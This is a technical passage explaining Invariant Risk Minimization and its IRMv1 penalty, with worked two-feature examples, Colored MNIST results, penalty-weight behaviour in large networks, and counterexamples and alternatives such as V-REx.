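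It can hold for both σ² = 10 and σ² = 20 only if b = 0, and then a is 0 or 1. This leaves the zero predictor, with a summed squared error of 60, and the invariant predictor, which is the solution because its error is only 30. For a single value of σ², the condition describes an ellipse through the origin, or an ellipsoid when there are more inputs. Several ellipsoids can intersect in separate pieces, so Arjovsky and colleagues warn that the result depends on where training starts.

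The theorem guarantees only that some suitable Φ exists. Representations with more than one independent feature must pass a stricter test, which affects how many environments the method needs.

### IRMv1

The last step removes the restriction to squared error. When the classifier is a single number w, the normal equation says that the derivative of the risk with respect to w is zero, and a derivative exists for any differentiable loss. The result is IRMv1:

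minimise over Φ: the sum over e in 𝓔_tr of [ R^e(Φ) + λ · ‖∇_{w | w = 1.0} R^e(w · Φ)‖² ].

- Φ is now the entire predictor. It takes an input and returns the prediction, usually through a neural network.
- w is a dummy classifier, a single number that multiplies the prediction. It stays at 1.0 and training never updates it.
- ∇_{w | w = 1.0} is the derivative with respect to w, taken at w = 1.0. If the model has several outputs, w multiplies them all.
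- λ is the penalty weight. At λ = 0, IRMv1 is ERM. As λ grows without limit, it approaches the constrained problem with a linear classifier.

The penalty for each environment depends on that environment alone, so no term compares one environment with another. Invariance comes about indirectly, because every environment must have the same best multiplier, 1.0.

### What the gradient measures

The derivative shows whether multiplying all the predictions by a constant would reduce the risk in this environment. A negative derivative means that the predictions are too small in magnitude and a constant slightly above 1 would help, while a positive one means that they are too large. With a convex loss, a derivative of zero means that no multiplier would do better than 1.

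Write φ for the prediction Φ(X). For squared loss with the customary factor of 1/2, the derivative is

E[(φ − Y) φ].

For the logistic loss log(1 + exp(−φY)), with labels −1 and +1, it is

−E[ Yφ / (1 + exp(Yφ)) ].

Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, write both formulas as the mean of φ · (m(φ) − Y), with an extra factor of 1/2 for the logistic loss above. Here m(φ) is the mean label that the output implies, which is φ itself for squared loss and tanh(φ/2) for logistic loss. The gradient is thus an average of the difference between the implied mean label and the actual label, weighted by φ so that large outputs count more.

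A small gradient therefore doesn't always indicate invariance. If a predictor gets nearly everything right in training, rescaling it can barely reduce its risk, whichever features it uses. Yoshida and Slavakis (2025) show in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* that if the summed training risk is at most δ, the squared gradient in each environment is at most 2Lδ, where L bounds how fast the gradient can change as w changes.

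### The penalty in the two-bit environments

The two-bit environments (0.25, 0.1) and (0.25, 0.2) are simple enough to work through by hand. In this notation, which comes from Kamath and colleagues, the first number is the error rate of X1 and the second is that of X2. The mean of X1·Y is 1 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 in both environments. The mean of X2·Y is 0.8 in the first environment and 0.6 in the second. X1², X2² and Y² all equal 1.

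With half the squared error as the loss, the predictor 0.5·X1 has a risk of (1 − 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25)/2 = 0.375 in each environment. The gradient of this risk is the mean of φ² minus the mean of φY, which is 0.25 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0, so the penalty is zero.

The best predictor from X2 on the pooled data is 0.7·X2. Its gradient is 0.49 − 0.7 × 0.8 = −0.07 in the first environment and 0.49 − 0.7 × 0.6 = +0.07 in the second. The best coefficient is 0.8 in the first environment and 0.6 in the second, so scaling the prediction up would reduce the error in the first, and scaling it down would reduce the error in the second. These gradients cancel when averaged over the pool, so ERM does not detect them. IRMv1 squares each gradient before combining them, so they do not cancel in its penalty.

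| Predictor | Risk, first environment | Risk, second environment | Gradients | Summed penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5·X1 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| 0.7·X2 | 0.185 | 0.325 | −0.07 and +0.07 | 0.0098 |
| 0.29·X1 + 0.60·X2 (ERM) | 0.167 | 0.269 | −0.042 and +0.042 | 0.0036 |

The summed risk is 0.75 for 0.5·X1 and 0.51 for 0.7·X2. The IRMv1 objective is lower for the stable feature, X1, only when the penalty of 0.0098λ on 0.7·X2 exceeds the 0.24 difference in risk, which requires λ above about 24.5. The threshold is similar under logistic loss, where the gradient of a predictor based on X2 is the size of its output times the gap between its confidence and its accuracy. At a confidence of 0.85, with accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8, the threshold is about 18.6.

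ERM's own solution combines both features and has a lower risk and a smaller penalty than 0.7·X2, so 0.5·X1 needs a larger λ, above about 87, to score better than it. In practice IRMv1 can use any combination of the two features, not just the ones compared here, and the best combination changes gradually with λ. The last column below gives the risk in an environment where X2 is wrong 90% of the time.

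| λ | Weight on X1 | Weight on X2 | Summed training risk | Summed penalty | Risk with X2 reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ERM) | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.436 | 0.0036 | 0.985 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.505 | 0.0006 | 0.646 |
| 1,000 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.661 | 0.00004 | 0.438 |
| No limit | 0.50 | 0 | 0.750 | 0 | 0.375 |

From λ ≈ 40 upwards, X1 has the larger weight, so the prediction takes the sign of X1 and the accuracy with X2 reversed is already 75%. The risk needs a much larger λ to recover, and at λ = 100 it is still worse than the 0.5 from always predicting zero. For large λ the weight on X2 is roughly 105/λ, so it never reaches zero.

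Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, find the same gradual shrinkage more generally. For a single linear feature with coefficient β, the gradient in environment e is −c_e β + q_e β², where c_e is the mean of XY and q_e the mean of X². Near β = 0 the squared gradient is about c_e²β², which shrinks as β does. In their model, some other penalties remove a feature completely at a finite λ, whereas IRMv1 only weakens it. They also predict that the higher-order terms can make β shrink unevenly as λ grows, with sharp drops at large λ, and they observed uneven shrinkage in their experiments.

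The same formula reveals a trap for the stable feature. The penalty near zero depends on how well a feature predicts the label, whether or not that relation varies between environments. For the predictor a·X1, the total that IRMv1 minimises is

1 − a + a² + 2λ a² (a − 0.5)².

The best value is a = 0.5 for every λ, but once λ exceeds 16, a second minimum appears close to a = 0. At λ = 1,000, this minimum is at a = 0.001, where the total is about 1. As a increases from there, the total rises to about 8.6, then falls to 0.75 at a = 0.5. Gradient descent that starts from very small predictions will not get over that barrier, even though X1 is the feature the model should use. Huh and Baidya report that networks trained with this penalty often ended up predicting zero for every input.

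They also point out that penalties in general enforce a constraint exactly only if the weight grows without limit, which makes training slow and unstable. A standard alternative, the augmented Lagrangian method, adds a second term for each constraint and adjusts its coefficient according to how badly the model still violates the constraint. This works with a moderate penalty weight, around 10 in their description. Choosing λ for IRMv1 is also difficult in practice, because good performance on the training environments does not indicate a good value of λ.

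### Estimating the penalty from mini-batches

Networks train on small random batches, so the gradient in each environment is an estimate. The average gradient over a batch is correct on average, but its square is too large on average by the variance of the estimate, because random errors no longer cancel after squaring. For 0.5·X1, the gradient of a single example has mean zero and variance 0.1875, so with 100 examples the squared average has an expected value of 0.0019 per environment instead of zero. That is more than a third of the true penalty on 0.7·X2, which is 0.0049 per environment.

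Arjovsky and colleagues avoid this bias by estimating the gradient separately on two independent batches from the same environment and multiplying the estimates. Since the errors are independent, the expected product is the square of the true gradient. The product may be negative in a single step, but the errors average out over many steps.

The formula in *Invariant Risk Minimization* differs from the code in the paper's appendix. The formula pairs the examples of two batches, multiplies the gradients within each pair, and sums the products. With b pairs, this estimates b times the penalty. The code averages the gradients in each half of the data and then multiplies the two averages. This estimates the penalty itself, with much less noise. For 0.5·X1 and two batches of 50, the standard error is 0.0038 with the code's method and 0.027 from averaging the 50 paired products.

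In outline, training works as follows:

```
for each training step:
    risk = 0
    penalty = 0
    for each training environment e:
        draw a random batch from e and split it into halves A and B
        w = 1.0
        g_A = derivative with respect to w of the mean loss of w * phi(x) on A
        g_B = derivative with respect to w of the mean loss of w * phi(x) on B
        risk = risk + mean loss of phi(x) on A and B
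        penalty = penalty + g_A * g_B
    change the parameters of phi to reduce risk + lambda * penalty
```

The last line differentiates g_A and g_B, which are already derivatives, with respect to the network's parameters. Automatic differentiation software can do this if it records how the first derivative was computed. For squared and logistic loss, one can also code the gradient formulas directly, and ordinary training code is then enough. The 2019 sample program leaves the penalty unweighted and multiplies the risk by 0.00001, which is equivalent to λ = 100,000.

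The order of squaring and averaging affects more than noise. Yoshida and Slavakis deliberately square each example's gradient before averaging so that the result is linear in the data distribution, which lets weighted combinations of the training environments stand in for unseen ones. They prove that their quantity is never smaller than the IRMv1 penalty, but it can be much larger. For the perfectly invariant predictor 0.5·X1, it is 0.1875 in each environment because it also penalises noise in the labels.

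### What a linear classifier lets through

Definition 3 compares w with every possible function of the features, while IRMv1 compares it only with other multipliers. Arjovsky and colleagues examine the effect of this restriction in section 3.3 of their paper. A flexible enough Φ can produce any invariant predictor by itself with the multiplier left at 1.0, so the restriction does not exclude the right answer. Kamath and colleagues prove this for squared and logistic loss. Multiplying an invariant predictor by a constant is the same as multiplying its classifier by that constant, which cannot lower the risk in any environment because the classifier is already optimal in each one.

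The restriction lets in wrong answers. The example in the 2019 paper is a representation that maps every input to zero. Every multiplier then gives the same prediction, so 1.0 is as good as any other and the penalty is zero. But if the labels' mean is not zero, an unrestricted classifier would do better by always predicting that mean. Like any constant representation, this one also violates the criterion if the mean differs between environments.

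More generally, errors at different outputs can cancel. Suppose a predictor trained with squared loss outputs 1 for half of the examples, whose mean label is 0.8, and 0.5 for the other half, whose mean label is 0.9. The first output is too high and the second too low, but the gradient is (1 × 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.4)/2 = 0. Huh and Baidya explain that full IRM requires that no small change to the output, of any form, would reduce the risk in any environment, while IRMv1 checks only changes proportional to the output. IRMv1 therefore controls an average over all outputs, whereas the criterion has a separate condition for each one.

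Arjovsky and colleagues expected the risk term to deal with this. It rules out the all-zero representation whenever the inputs contain useful information, and they argue that, in general, minimising the risk will push Φ towards predictions that no other classifier, linear or not, could improve. They offer no proof, and they leave three questions to future work: whether there are non-invariant predictors that neither the risk term nor the penalty rules out, what a larger class of classifiers would gain, and how to build a penalty for it. Kamath and colleagues answered the first with a pair of two-bit environments in which IRMv1, even with unlimited data, selects a predictor that uses X2.

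## Training with the penalty: Colored MNIST, the penalty weight and large networks

### Simulations with known coefficients

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRMv1 in two experiments. One uses data generated from known linear equations, so that they could compare the learned coefficients with the true ones. It extends Example 1 to ten causes and ten effects of Y. The three environments supply 1,000 examples each and differ in a number e (0.2, 2 or 5), which sets a noise level. Three two-way choices give eight variants of the experiment: whether e sets the noise in Y or in its effects, whether a hidden variable influences all the others, and whether a rotation mixes causes with effects in every input. The researchers used the environment with e = 5 to choose λ.

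IRMv1 estimated the coefficients more accurately than ERM in all eight variants, usually by orders of magnitude. It was also much more accurate than invariant causal prediction, which rejected most of the true causes and so had large errors on the causes and small errors on the effects.

However, the comparison with invariant causal prediction is uneven, because only one of the eight variants meets all of that method's assumptions. That variant has no hidden variable, no rotation and the same noise in Y in every environment. The simulations therefore mainly show that IRM works in a wider range of problems.

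### The Colored MNIST experiment

The other experiment became the standard test of IRM. Arjovsky and colleagues built Colored MNIST from the handwritten digits in three steps:

1. Give each image a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip this label with probability 0.25 to get the final label.
3. Copy the final label, flip the copy with probability 0.2 in one training environment, 0.1 in the other and 0.9 in the test environment, and colour the image red if the result is 1 and green if it is 0.

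As in the two-bit environments, the digit alone allows 75% accuracy everywhere, and the colour alone gives 85% in training but 10% at test.

| Model | Accuracy in training (%) | Accuracy at test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| IRM | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| ERM on grayscale images | 73.5 | 73.0 |
| Best possible without colour | 75 | 75 |

IRM recovered most of the accuracy that ERM lost. Its accuracy still fell by four points between training and test, against half a point for the grayscale model, so it probably still used the colour a little. Arjovsky and colleagues also plotted the share of positive labels at each value of the network's output, separately for each environment. An invariant predictor would give the same curve in every environment. IRM's curves were much closer together than ERM's but separated at the extreme outputs, and they suggest that too few examples fall there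 for the difference to have a noticeable effect on the penalty.

The way the settings were chosen is a serious reason for caution about the 66.9%. According to Kamath and colleagues, the 2019 experiment used arbitrary settings for ERM, but for IRM it tried many random settings and kept the network with the best worst-case accuracy over the two training environments and the test environment. IRM's settings were therefore chosen using information that a user would not have.

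Kamath and colleagues repeated the experiment 100 times with random settings from the same ranges, using squared loss, and looked at the whole spread of results. IRMv1 still had a clearly lower test loss than ERM, so its advantage does not depend entirely on the selection. But the network with the lowest training objective had a notably worse test loss than always predicting zero. Ahuja and colleagues also reran IRM and got a test accuracy of 62.8%, with a standard deviation of 9.6 points over ten runs, compared with 2.5 points in the original. IRM can clearly solve Colored MNIST, but not reliably, and we cannot tell from the training data which runs have succeeded.

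### When to raise the penalty weight

The 2019 experiment changed λ during training, which took 501 steps, each on the full dataset. For the first 50 to 250 steps λ was 1, which is close to ordinary training, and then it jumped to a value between 100 and 1,000,000. The search drew both the step of the jump and the new value at random, so the schedule was also selected using the test environment.

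The two-bit environments show why the delay helps. For the predictor a·X1 + b·X2 with squared loss, the gradients in the two environments have the average

G = a² + b² + 0.7ab − 0.5a − 0.7b

and differ by 0.2·b(1 − a). The summed penalty is therefore

2G² + 0.02·b²(1 − a)².

The first term is zero when no rescaling of the predictions would reduce the pooled risk. The pairs (a, b) with this property form an ellipse that passes through the zero predictor, the ERM solution (0.29, 0.60) and the invariant predictor (0.5, 0). When λ is large, the first term is much steeper than the second, so gradient descent quickly reaches the ellipse and then moves slowly along it towards smaller b. It ends close to the invariant predictor if it starts from the ERM solution, but close to the zero predictor if it starts with very small weights.

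The centre of the ellipse is half the ERM solution, and the term 2G² pushes the weights away from it. In this model, ordinary training must therefore get roughly halfway to the ERM solution before λ rises, or the predictions shrink to zero. The jump in λ can also come too late for a large network, because once the network has memorised its training labels, the penalty is nearly zero and can no longer change the weights much.

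Kamath and colleagues found that standard optimisers sometimes stopped in local minima even on the two-bit problem, which has only a handful of parameters. For their theoretical results, they computed all the stationary points and compared them. Real networks have many more places where an optimiser can get stuck than the two-bit problem does.

A very large λ also produces very large gradients. Dividing the whole objective by λ reduces them without moving its minimum. The 2019 sample program does this by giving the risk a weight of 0.00001. But it takes 50,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.001, so over the whole run the risk can move a coefficient by at most 0.0005 times the risk's largest gradient. The penalty therefore causes almost all the change in the coefficients. The program starts every coefficient at 1, and they would barely move if it started them at zero.

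### Exact invariance in finite data

With finite data, λ should be smaller than the largest value optimisation allows, because even a truly invariant feature has a slightly different relation to the label in each sample.

Kamath and colleagues illustrate this with three two-bit environments, (0.25, 0.1), (0.25, 0.2) and (0.25, 0.3). With these exact values, the solution to the constrained problem is the invariant predictor 0.5·X1. They then change the values slightly, as sampling would, to (0.245, 0.105), (0.255, 0.195) and (0.251, 0.302). The best coefficient on X1 is now 0.51, 0.49 and 0.498 in the three environments, so only the zero predictor satisfies all three constraints. IRMv1 gives nearly the same result on both sets of environments while λ is small, but on the altered set its solution jumps to the zero predictor as λ grows.

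In the altered environments, the predictor 0.5·X1 has gradients of −0.005, 0.005 and 0.001, so its summed penalty is only 0.000051. Its summed risk is 1.126, compared with 1.5 for the zero predictor. The zero predictor therefore has the lower objective once λ exceeds about 7,300, which is well inside the range that the 2019 experiment searched.

An error of 0.005 in the flip rate of X1 is typical of a sample of 7,500 examples. With n examples per environment, sampling error alone gives 0.5·X1 an expected squared gradient of 0.1875/n in each environment, while its risk is 0.125 lower than the zero predictor's. On average, the zero predictor therefore has the lower penalised loss when λ is greater than about two-thirds of n. Multiplying the gradients of two separate batches removes this bias on average over many datasets, but any one dataset still has chance differences.

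The suitable range of λ thus depends on the amount of data. Kamath and colleagues suggest that λ could grow with the sample at an appropriate rate, or that the constraint should allow a small violation, though they leave open how to implement this for full IRM. Wang and colleagues saw the same dependence in their 2026 comparison of invariance penalties, which began to damage stable features at lower strengths with 256 examples per environment than with 8,192.

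### Large networks

The network in the 2019 experiment was small, with two hidden layers of between 64 and 511 units. Its training accuracy under ERM was 87.4%, only slightly above the 85% that can be achieved with colour alone, so it had memorised few of the images whose colour predicts the wrong label. A much larger network can fit every training label, including the quarter that step 2 made wrong.

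In that case the penalty is zero or close to it. For squared loss, the gradient in each environment is the mean of (φ − Y)φ, which is zero if the output φ equals the label on every example. For logistic loss, the gradient never reaches zero, but it soon becomes negligible as Yφ grows. If Yφ is 10 for every example, the gradient has a size of 10/(1 + e¹⁰), or about 0.00045. Its square is about 0.0000002, so even λ = 1,000,000 adds only about 0.2 to the objective in each environment.

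With squared loss, a network that has memorised its data has a total objective of zero at every λ, while 0.5·X1 has a summed risk of 0.75 in the original pair of environments. IRMv1 then has the same minimum as ERM. The objective is zero whether the network follows the digit or the colour, as long as it memorises the exceptions, but only the network that follows the digit works on new images with reversed colours.

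Replacing IRMv1 with the full criterion would not solve this problem. If no two training images are identical, a representation that keeps the whole image trivially satisfies the criterion, as does the one that keeps the camera's name.

Two papers from 2022 documented the problem in large networks. Lin and colleagues introduced Bayesian IRM in one, and Zhou and colleagues introduced Sparse IRM in the other. According to Yoshida and Slavakis, both groups found that features could still depend on spurious information when the gradients were zero. Yoshida and Slavakis looked for this on Colored MNIST with ResNet-18, an image network with about 11 million parameters. Over the last 50 passes through the data, IRMv1's training penalty was close to zero, but its test accuracy was lower than that of two modified versions whose penalties stayed larger.

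However, IRMv1 still reached 64.7% test accuracy in that experiment, against 30.9% for ERM. The argument about memorisation concerns the minimum of the objective, and training may stop well before reaching it. A large network makes IRMv1 unreliable but does not always make it equivalent to ERM.

### Limiting what the network can fit

The most direct response is to stop the network from memorising. Sparse IRM removes connections during training so that the network has less capacity to fit exceptions. Bayesian IRM keeps the full network but replaces a single estimate with a posterior distribution, which describes how uncertain the estimate is given the data. It encourages this distribution to be the same across environments. Accounting for uncertainty is meant to give less weight to a fit based on a few accidental examples.

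Yoshida and Slavakis did not develop Bayesian IRM, although they tested it alongside a method of their own. On Colored MNIST with ResNet-18, Bayesian IRM reached 66.5% accuracy, about two points more than IRMv1. Averaged over four datasets, its advantage over IRMv1 was only 0.6 points.

### Solving the game

In the game of Ahuja and colleagues, the average of the environments' classifiers makes the predictions. The game needs no gradient penalty and hence no λ. They tried one version with a fixed representation, which passes on the input unchanged, and one with a trained representation. The table gives test accuracies from their own experiments, with standard deviations over ten runs. In the last dataset, small patches of noise in particular places take the role of the colour.

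| Dataset | Game, fixed representation (%) | Game, trained representation (%) | IRM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 59.9 ± 2.7 | 49.1 ± 3.4 | 62.8 ± 9.6 |
| Colored Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 69.3 ± 5.8 | 70.2 ± 1.5 | 55.3 ± 12.4 |
| Colored Desprites (simple shapes) | 48.6 ± 3.1 | 50.0 ± 0.2 | 51.8 ± 6.0 |
| Fashion MNIST with noise patches | 62.0 ± 2.0 | 61.5 ± 0.5 | 63.9 ± 11.0 |

On average, the game does better than IRM only on the coloured clothing. Its main benefit is that its results vary less from run to run. On the simple shapes, every method does about as well as random guessing.

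Training also does not settle into the equilibrium the theory describes. On the coloured clothing, training accuracy swings between about 88% and 75%. When it is high, the averaged classifier relies on the colour and errs on the examples where the colour misleads. The classifier for the environment with the less reliable colour then learns from these errors and moves against the colour, which lowers the accuracy. The other classifier restores the reliance on colour on its turn, and the cycle repeats. Ahuja and colleagues stop training in the low-accuracy phase, using a threshold they set by looking at the accuracy curve.

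Stopping there is a weak point, because the equivalence between equilibria and invariant predictors doesn't cover a point in the middle of an oscillation. It also requires knowing that the low-accuracy phase is the good one. The results suggest that training sometimes overshot. With the noise patches, the game with a trained representation scored 47.7% in training and 61.5% at test, whereas an invariant predictor would score the same on both. A predictor can do better where the patches are misleading only if it has learned to predict against them.

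A 2023 method by Zhang and colleagues keeps the two-level form of the original problem and simplifies the inner level. In Yoshida and Slavakis's test, it did better than IRMv1 on Colored MNIST, at 67.2%, but worse on the other three datasets.

### Treating the weight as part of the problem

Other remedies keep the penalty but change how it trades off against the risk. Pareto IRM, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2022, has three separate goals: minimising the ordinary risk, the IRMv1 penalty and a term that compares risks across environments. It searches for a solution where no goal can be improved without worsening another. A choice among such solutions remains, because minimising any weighted sum of the goals with positive weights produces one. In the two-bit environments, the best predictors at λ = 100 and λ = 1,000 are both optimal in this sense for risk and penalty, yet their risks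 differ widely when the colour reverses.

In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Total Variation Based Invariant Risk Minimization*, Wang, Lai and Zhong (2025) let a second network set λ. Their penalty is based on total variation, a measure of how much a function changes over its domain. It squares the average size of the gradient, whereas the usual penalty averages the squared sizes. The main network is trained to reduce the risk plus λ times the penalty, while the second network takes the main network's parameters as input and adjusts λ to increase that product. As in the 2019 schedule, this adversarial training starts late, after 2,000 passes through the data in their simulation.

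On the four classification tasks where the methods received labelled environments, accuracy rose from 86.7% with IRM to 89.4% on simulated data, from 76.3% to 79.5% on recognising smiles, from 64.7% to 66.7% on land cover in satellite data, and from 82.6% to 84.4% on predicting incomes. On house prices, the squared error fell from 0.459 to 0.338. Most of the gain seems to come from the changing weight, since a learned λ with the usual squared penalty did better on all five tasks than a fixed λ with the new penalty. The inventors reported these results themselves. Their Colored MNIST has ten digits and three colours, so its accuracies of 95% and above cannot be compared with the 2019 figures.

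The method's theoretical support is weaker than its experimental results. Because the penalty is never negative, the second network can always improve its objective by raising λ to the limit the parameters allow, and small samples cause problems when λ is that large. The convergence proof uses step sizes with a finite sum, so the parameters must converge whether or not the solution is good. If a network has memorised its training data, the penalty is zero and changing λ has no effect.

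### Extrapolating the penalty

Yoshida and Slavakis attribute the weakness of IRMv1 to training environments that are too similar. If a spurious feature behaves almost the same way in all of them, a network can use it and still have a small penalty. They propose computing the penalty on hypothetical environments that differ more than the real ones.

Their penalty, which squares each example's gradient before averaging, extends directly to weighted combinations of the training environments. The weights must sum to 1, but some may be negative, which gives combinations outside the range of the training data. The worst-case version uses the weights that make the penalty largest. With two environments and a lower limit of −1 on each weight, this is twice the larger penalty minus the smaller one. A simpler version adds the penalties together and penalises their variance across environments.

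The table shows test accuracies with ResNet-18. PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object, and VLCS combines four collections of photographs.

| Method | Colored MNIST (%) | Colored Fashion MNIST (%) | PACS (%) | VLCS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 30.9 | 28.4 | 76.7 | 57.7 |
| IRMv1 | 64.7 | 74.3 | 75.5 | 58.4 |
| Bayesian IRM | 66.5 | 75.5 | 76.3 | 56.7 |
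| Zhang and colleagues' method | 67.2 | 67.3 | 71.3 | 51.2 |
| IRMv1 with the variance version | 68.1 | 74.8 | 75.9 | 58.4 |

The variance version improves on IRMv1 by 3.4 points on Colored MNIST but by almost nothing elsewhere. Its standard deviation on PACS is 3.8 points, so the 0.4-point gain there is weak evidence of improvement. The worst-case version does better in small models but is less stable in large ones, which Yoshida and Slavakis attribute to abrupt changes in which environment has the largest penalty.

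It is also not clear that the method addresses memorisation. If every output equals its label, each example's gradient and the new penalty are both zero, whereas the penalty is positive for the invariant predictor 0.5·X1.

Yoshida and Slavakis also ran a linear simulation with five causes and five effects, in which the two training environments become more and more alike. The true coefficient is 1 on every cause and 0 on every effect, and the table gives the mean squared error for each group. The last column follows from their equations for ordinary least squares with unlimited data and does not appear in their paper.

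| Noise levels in the two environments | IRMv1: causes, effects | Worst-case version: causes, effects | Least squares: causes, effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 2 | 0.49, 0.21 | 0.22, 0.13 | 0.51, 0.02 |
| 0.2 and 1 | 0.80, 0.46 | 0.22, 0.21 | 0.82, 0.03 |
| 0.2 and 0.6 | 1.42, 0.69 | 1.01, 0.56 | 0.92, 0.04 |

The worst-case version improves on IRMv1 in every row. But IRMv1 hardly improves on least squares for the causes and is much worse for the effects. When the environments are most alike, least squares has smaller errors than either method. Large coefficients of opposite sign can partly cancel, so errors in the coefficients do not translate directly into prediction errors. Still, a model with all ten coefficients set to zero would have errors of 1 for the causes and 0 for the effects, which is better than both methods in the last row.

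## Predictors that pass the penalty but violate the criterion

Every invariant predictor has an IRMv1 penalty of zero, but so do some predictors that are not invariant. In Kamath and colleagues' counterexample, IRMv1 selects one of these non-invariant predictors even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation.

### A counterexample with two features

Their training environments are (0.1, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.25). X1 is wrong 10% of the time in both, while X2 is wrong 20% or 25% of the time. This looks like an easier problem than Colored MNIST, because here the stable feature is also the more accurate one. With squared loss, the invariant predictor is 0.8·X1. But as λ grows without limit, IRMv1 approaches

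φ = 0.625·X1 + 0.3307·X2.

This predictor outputs 0.9557 when both features are 1 and 0.2943 when only X1 is. Reversing both features reverses the sign of the output.

For squared loss, the penalty is zero if the mean of φ² equals the mean of Yφ in each environment. The mean of X1·Y is 0.8 in both environments. In the first, the mean of X2·Y is 0.6 and the mean of X1·X2 is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, so

mean of φ² = 0.625² + 0.3307² + 2 × 0.625 × 0.3307 × 0.48 = 0.698

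mean of Yφ = 0.625 × 0.8 + 0.3307 × 0.6 = 0.698.

In the second environment, both means are 0.665. No multiplier would reduce the risk in either environment, and φ passes.

The criterion asks for more. The mean label at each output must be the same in every environment, and it is not:

| Environment | Mean label where φ = 0.9557 | Mean label where φ = 0.2943 | Loss of φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.2), training | 0.946 | 0.385 | 0.15 |
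| (0.1, 0.25), training | 0.929 | 0.500 | 0.17 |
| (0.1, 0.9), test | 0 | 0.976 | 0.38 |

In training, φ's larger output is slightly too high and its smaller output is much too low. These errors cancel exactly in the gradient because the larger output is more common and also gets more weight. At test time, both labels are equally likely when φ is most confident.

The test loss is 0.18 for the invariant predictor and 0.30 for ERM. (Kamath and colleagues print 0.28 for ERM, but the outputs they list for it give 0.30.) IRMv1 is therefore worse than having no penalty. All three predictors predict the sign of X1, so they are right 90% of the time in every environment. They differ only in confidence, so someone who needs only the predicted class would lose nothing here by using IRMv1.

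### Why a larger penalty weight makes it worse

Write the predictor as a·X1 + b·X2. The gradients in the two training environments then differ by

0.1·b(1.6a − 1).

This is zero if b = 0, which is the invariant solution, but also if a = 0.625. ERM's weights are a = 0.69 on X1 and b = 0.25 on X2, so a only has to fall slightly to reach 0.625, and raising b makes up for the lost accuracy. The weight on X2 rises to 0.27 at λ = 1,000 and 0.32 at λ = 10,000, and the test loss rises from 0.30 to 0.33 and then 0.37.

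Léon Bottou, one of the inventors of IRM, found the general formula. If X1 has error rate α and c = 1 − 2α, the extra solutions have

a = 1/(2c) and b = ±√(1/2 − 1/(4c²)).

These predictors exist only if α is below about 0.146 or above 0.854. In Colored MNIST α is 0.25, so the standard test of IRM could not have revealed them. With logistic loss they also exist when α is below about 0.077, for example in the pair of environments (0.05, 0.1) and (0.05, 0.2).

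Adding more environments of the same kind does not make the penalty exclude φ. For any fixed predictor, the gradient is linear in the error rate of X2, so a predictor such as φ, whose gradient is zero at two error rates, has zero gradient at all of them. New environments can change only which passing predictor has the lowest risk. The invariant predictor has the lowest risk if the average error rate of X2 is between about 0.29 and 0.71. The full criterion excludes φ with any two different environments of this kind.

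### The same failure in neural networks

Kamath and colleagues then trained networks on a version of Colored MNIST with these error rates, using 100 random settings. With the 2019 network and squared loss, IRMv1 lost its advantage over ERM and had about the same test loss, although the theory predicts that it should do worse than ERM. For both methods, the network with the lowest training objective did about as badly as always predicting zero.

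One likely reason is that a network has to learn to read digits, while the two-bit model assumes it can do so perfectly. The failure became more apparent when the researchers gave the colour and the grayscale image separate branches. It was clearest when they swapped the roles, making colour the stable feature and the digit the spurious one. It was generally harder to see with logistic loss.

In *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021) reproduced the logistic case with the roles swapped. Of their 100 IRMv1 networks, the one with the lowest objective at λ = 1,000,000 had a test loss close to the theoretical value for the wrong solution.

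### What a stricter test must do

IRMv1 makes one comparison per environment, so two errors can cancel. Weighting the errors by φ³ instead of φ would catch this predictor. But a network produces thousands of different outputs, and other errors can still cancel under any short list of weights. Huh and Baidya show that such a list does not, in general, keep any fixed quantity equal across environments. Loosening the test so that the gradients only have to equal each other does not help either, because a = 0.625 then passes with any weight on X2.

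Several researchers have therefore replaced the test. The table compares four replacements on the counterexample and on Example 1, where the noise in Y has variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. It shows which features remain in a linear predictor with unlimited data as the penalty weight goes to infinity. The entries follow from the formulas, not from experiments.

| Method | What must hold in the training environments | Counterexample | Example 1 |
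|---|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | No multiplier reduces the risk | X1 and X2 | X1 |
| Equal risks (V-REx) | The risk is the same | X1 | X2 |
| Calibration of the mean | The mean label at each output equals the output | X1 | X1 |
| Mutual information | The label's distribution given the features is the same | X1 | No linear feature passes |
| Reciprocal twin (MRI-v1) | The mean of Yφ is the same | X1 | None |

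All four repair the counterexample, but only calibration of the mean also gives the right answer in Example 1.

### Equal risks

Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, penalise differences in risk. Their method, V-REx, minimises

sum over e of R^e(φ) + λ · Var(R^1(φ), …, R^m(φ)),

where m is the number of training environments. The idea is that if the risk changes between training environments, it will change further when the same shift becomes larger. The penalty can therefore raise the risk in the easiest environment just to bring it level with the others.

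In the counterexample, the two risks differ by an amount proportional to b(0.8a − 1), so they are equal only if b = 0 or a = 1.25. Setting a = 1.25 makes the predictor overconfident, with a loss of at least 0.28 compared with 0.18 for 0.8·X1, so V-REx favours the invariant predictor when its penalty weight λ is large. The invariant predictor has a lower objective than ERM's solution only when λ exceeds about 1,600. But here a larger λ helps, and at λ = 10,000 the weight on X2 is down to about 0.05.

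Example 1 shows the cost. The squared error of a·X1 + b·X2 there is

σ²[(a + b − 1)² + (b − 1)²] + b².

The risk is the same at σ² = 10 and σ² = 20 only if a = 0 and b = 1. The predictor with equal risks is therefore "Y equals X2", and an intervention on X2 can ruin its predictions because it uses no other variable. Krueger and colleagues found the same weakness in experiments with V-REx. It did poorly on the linear tests from 2019 in which the noise in Y varies, because it does not distinguish a badly fitted environment from a noisy one.

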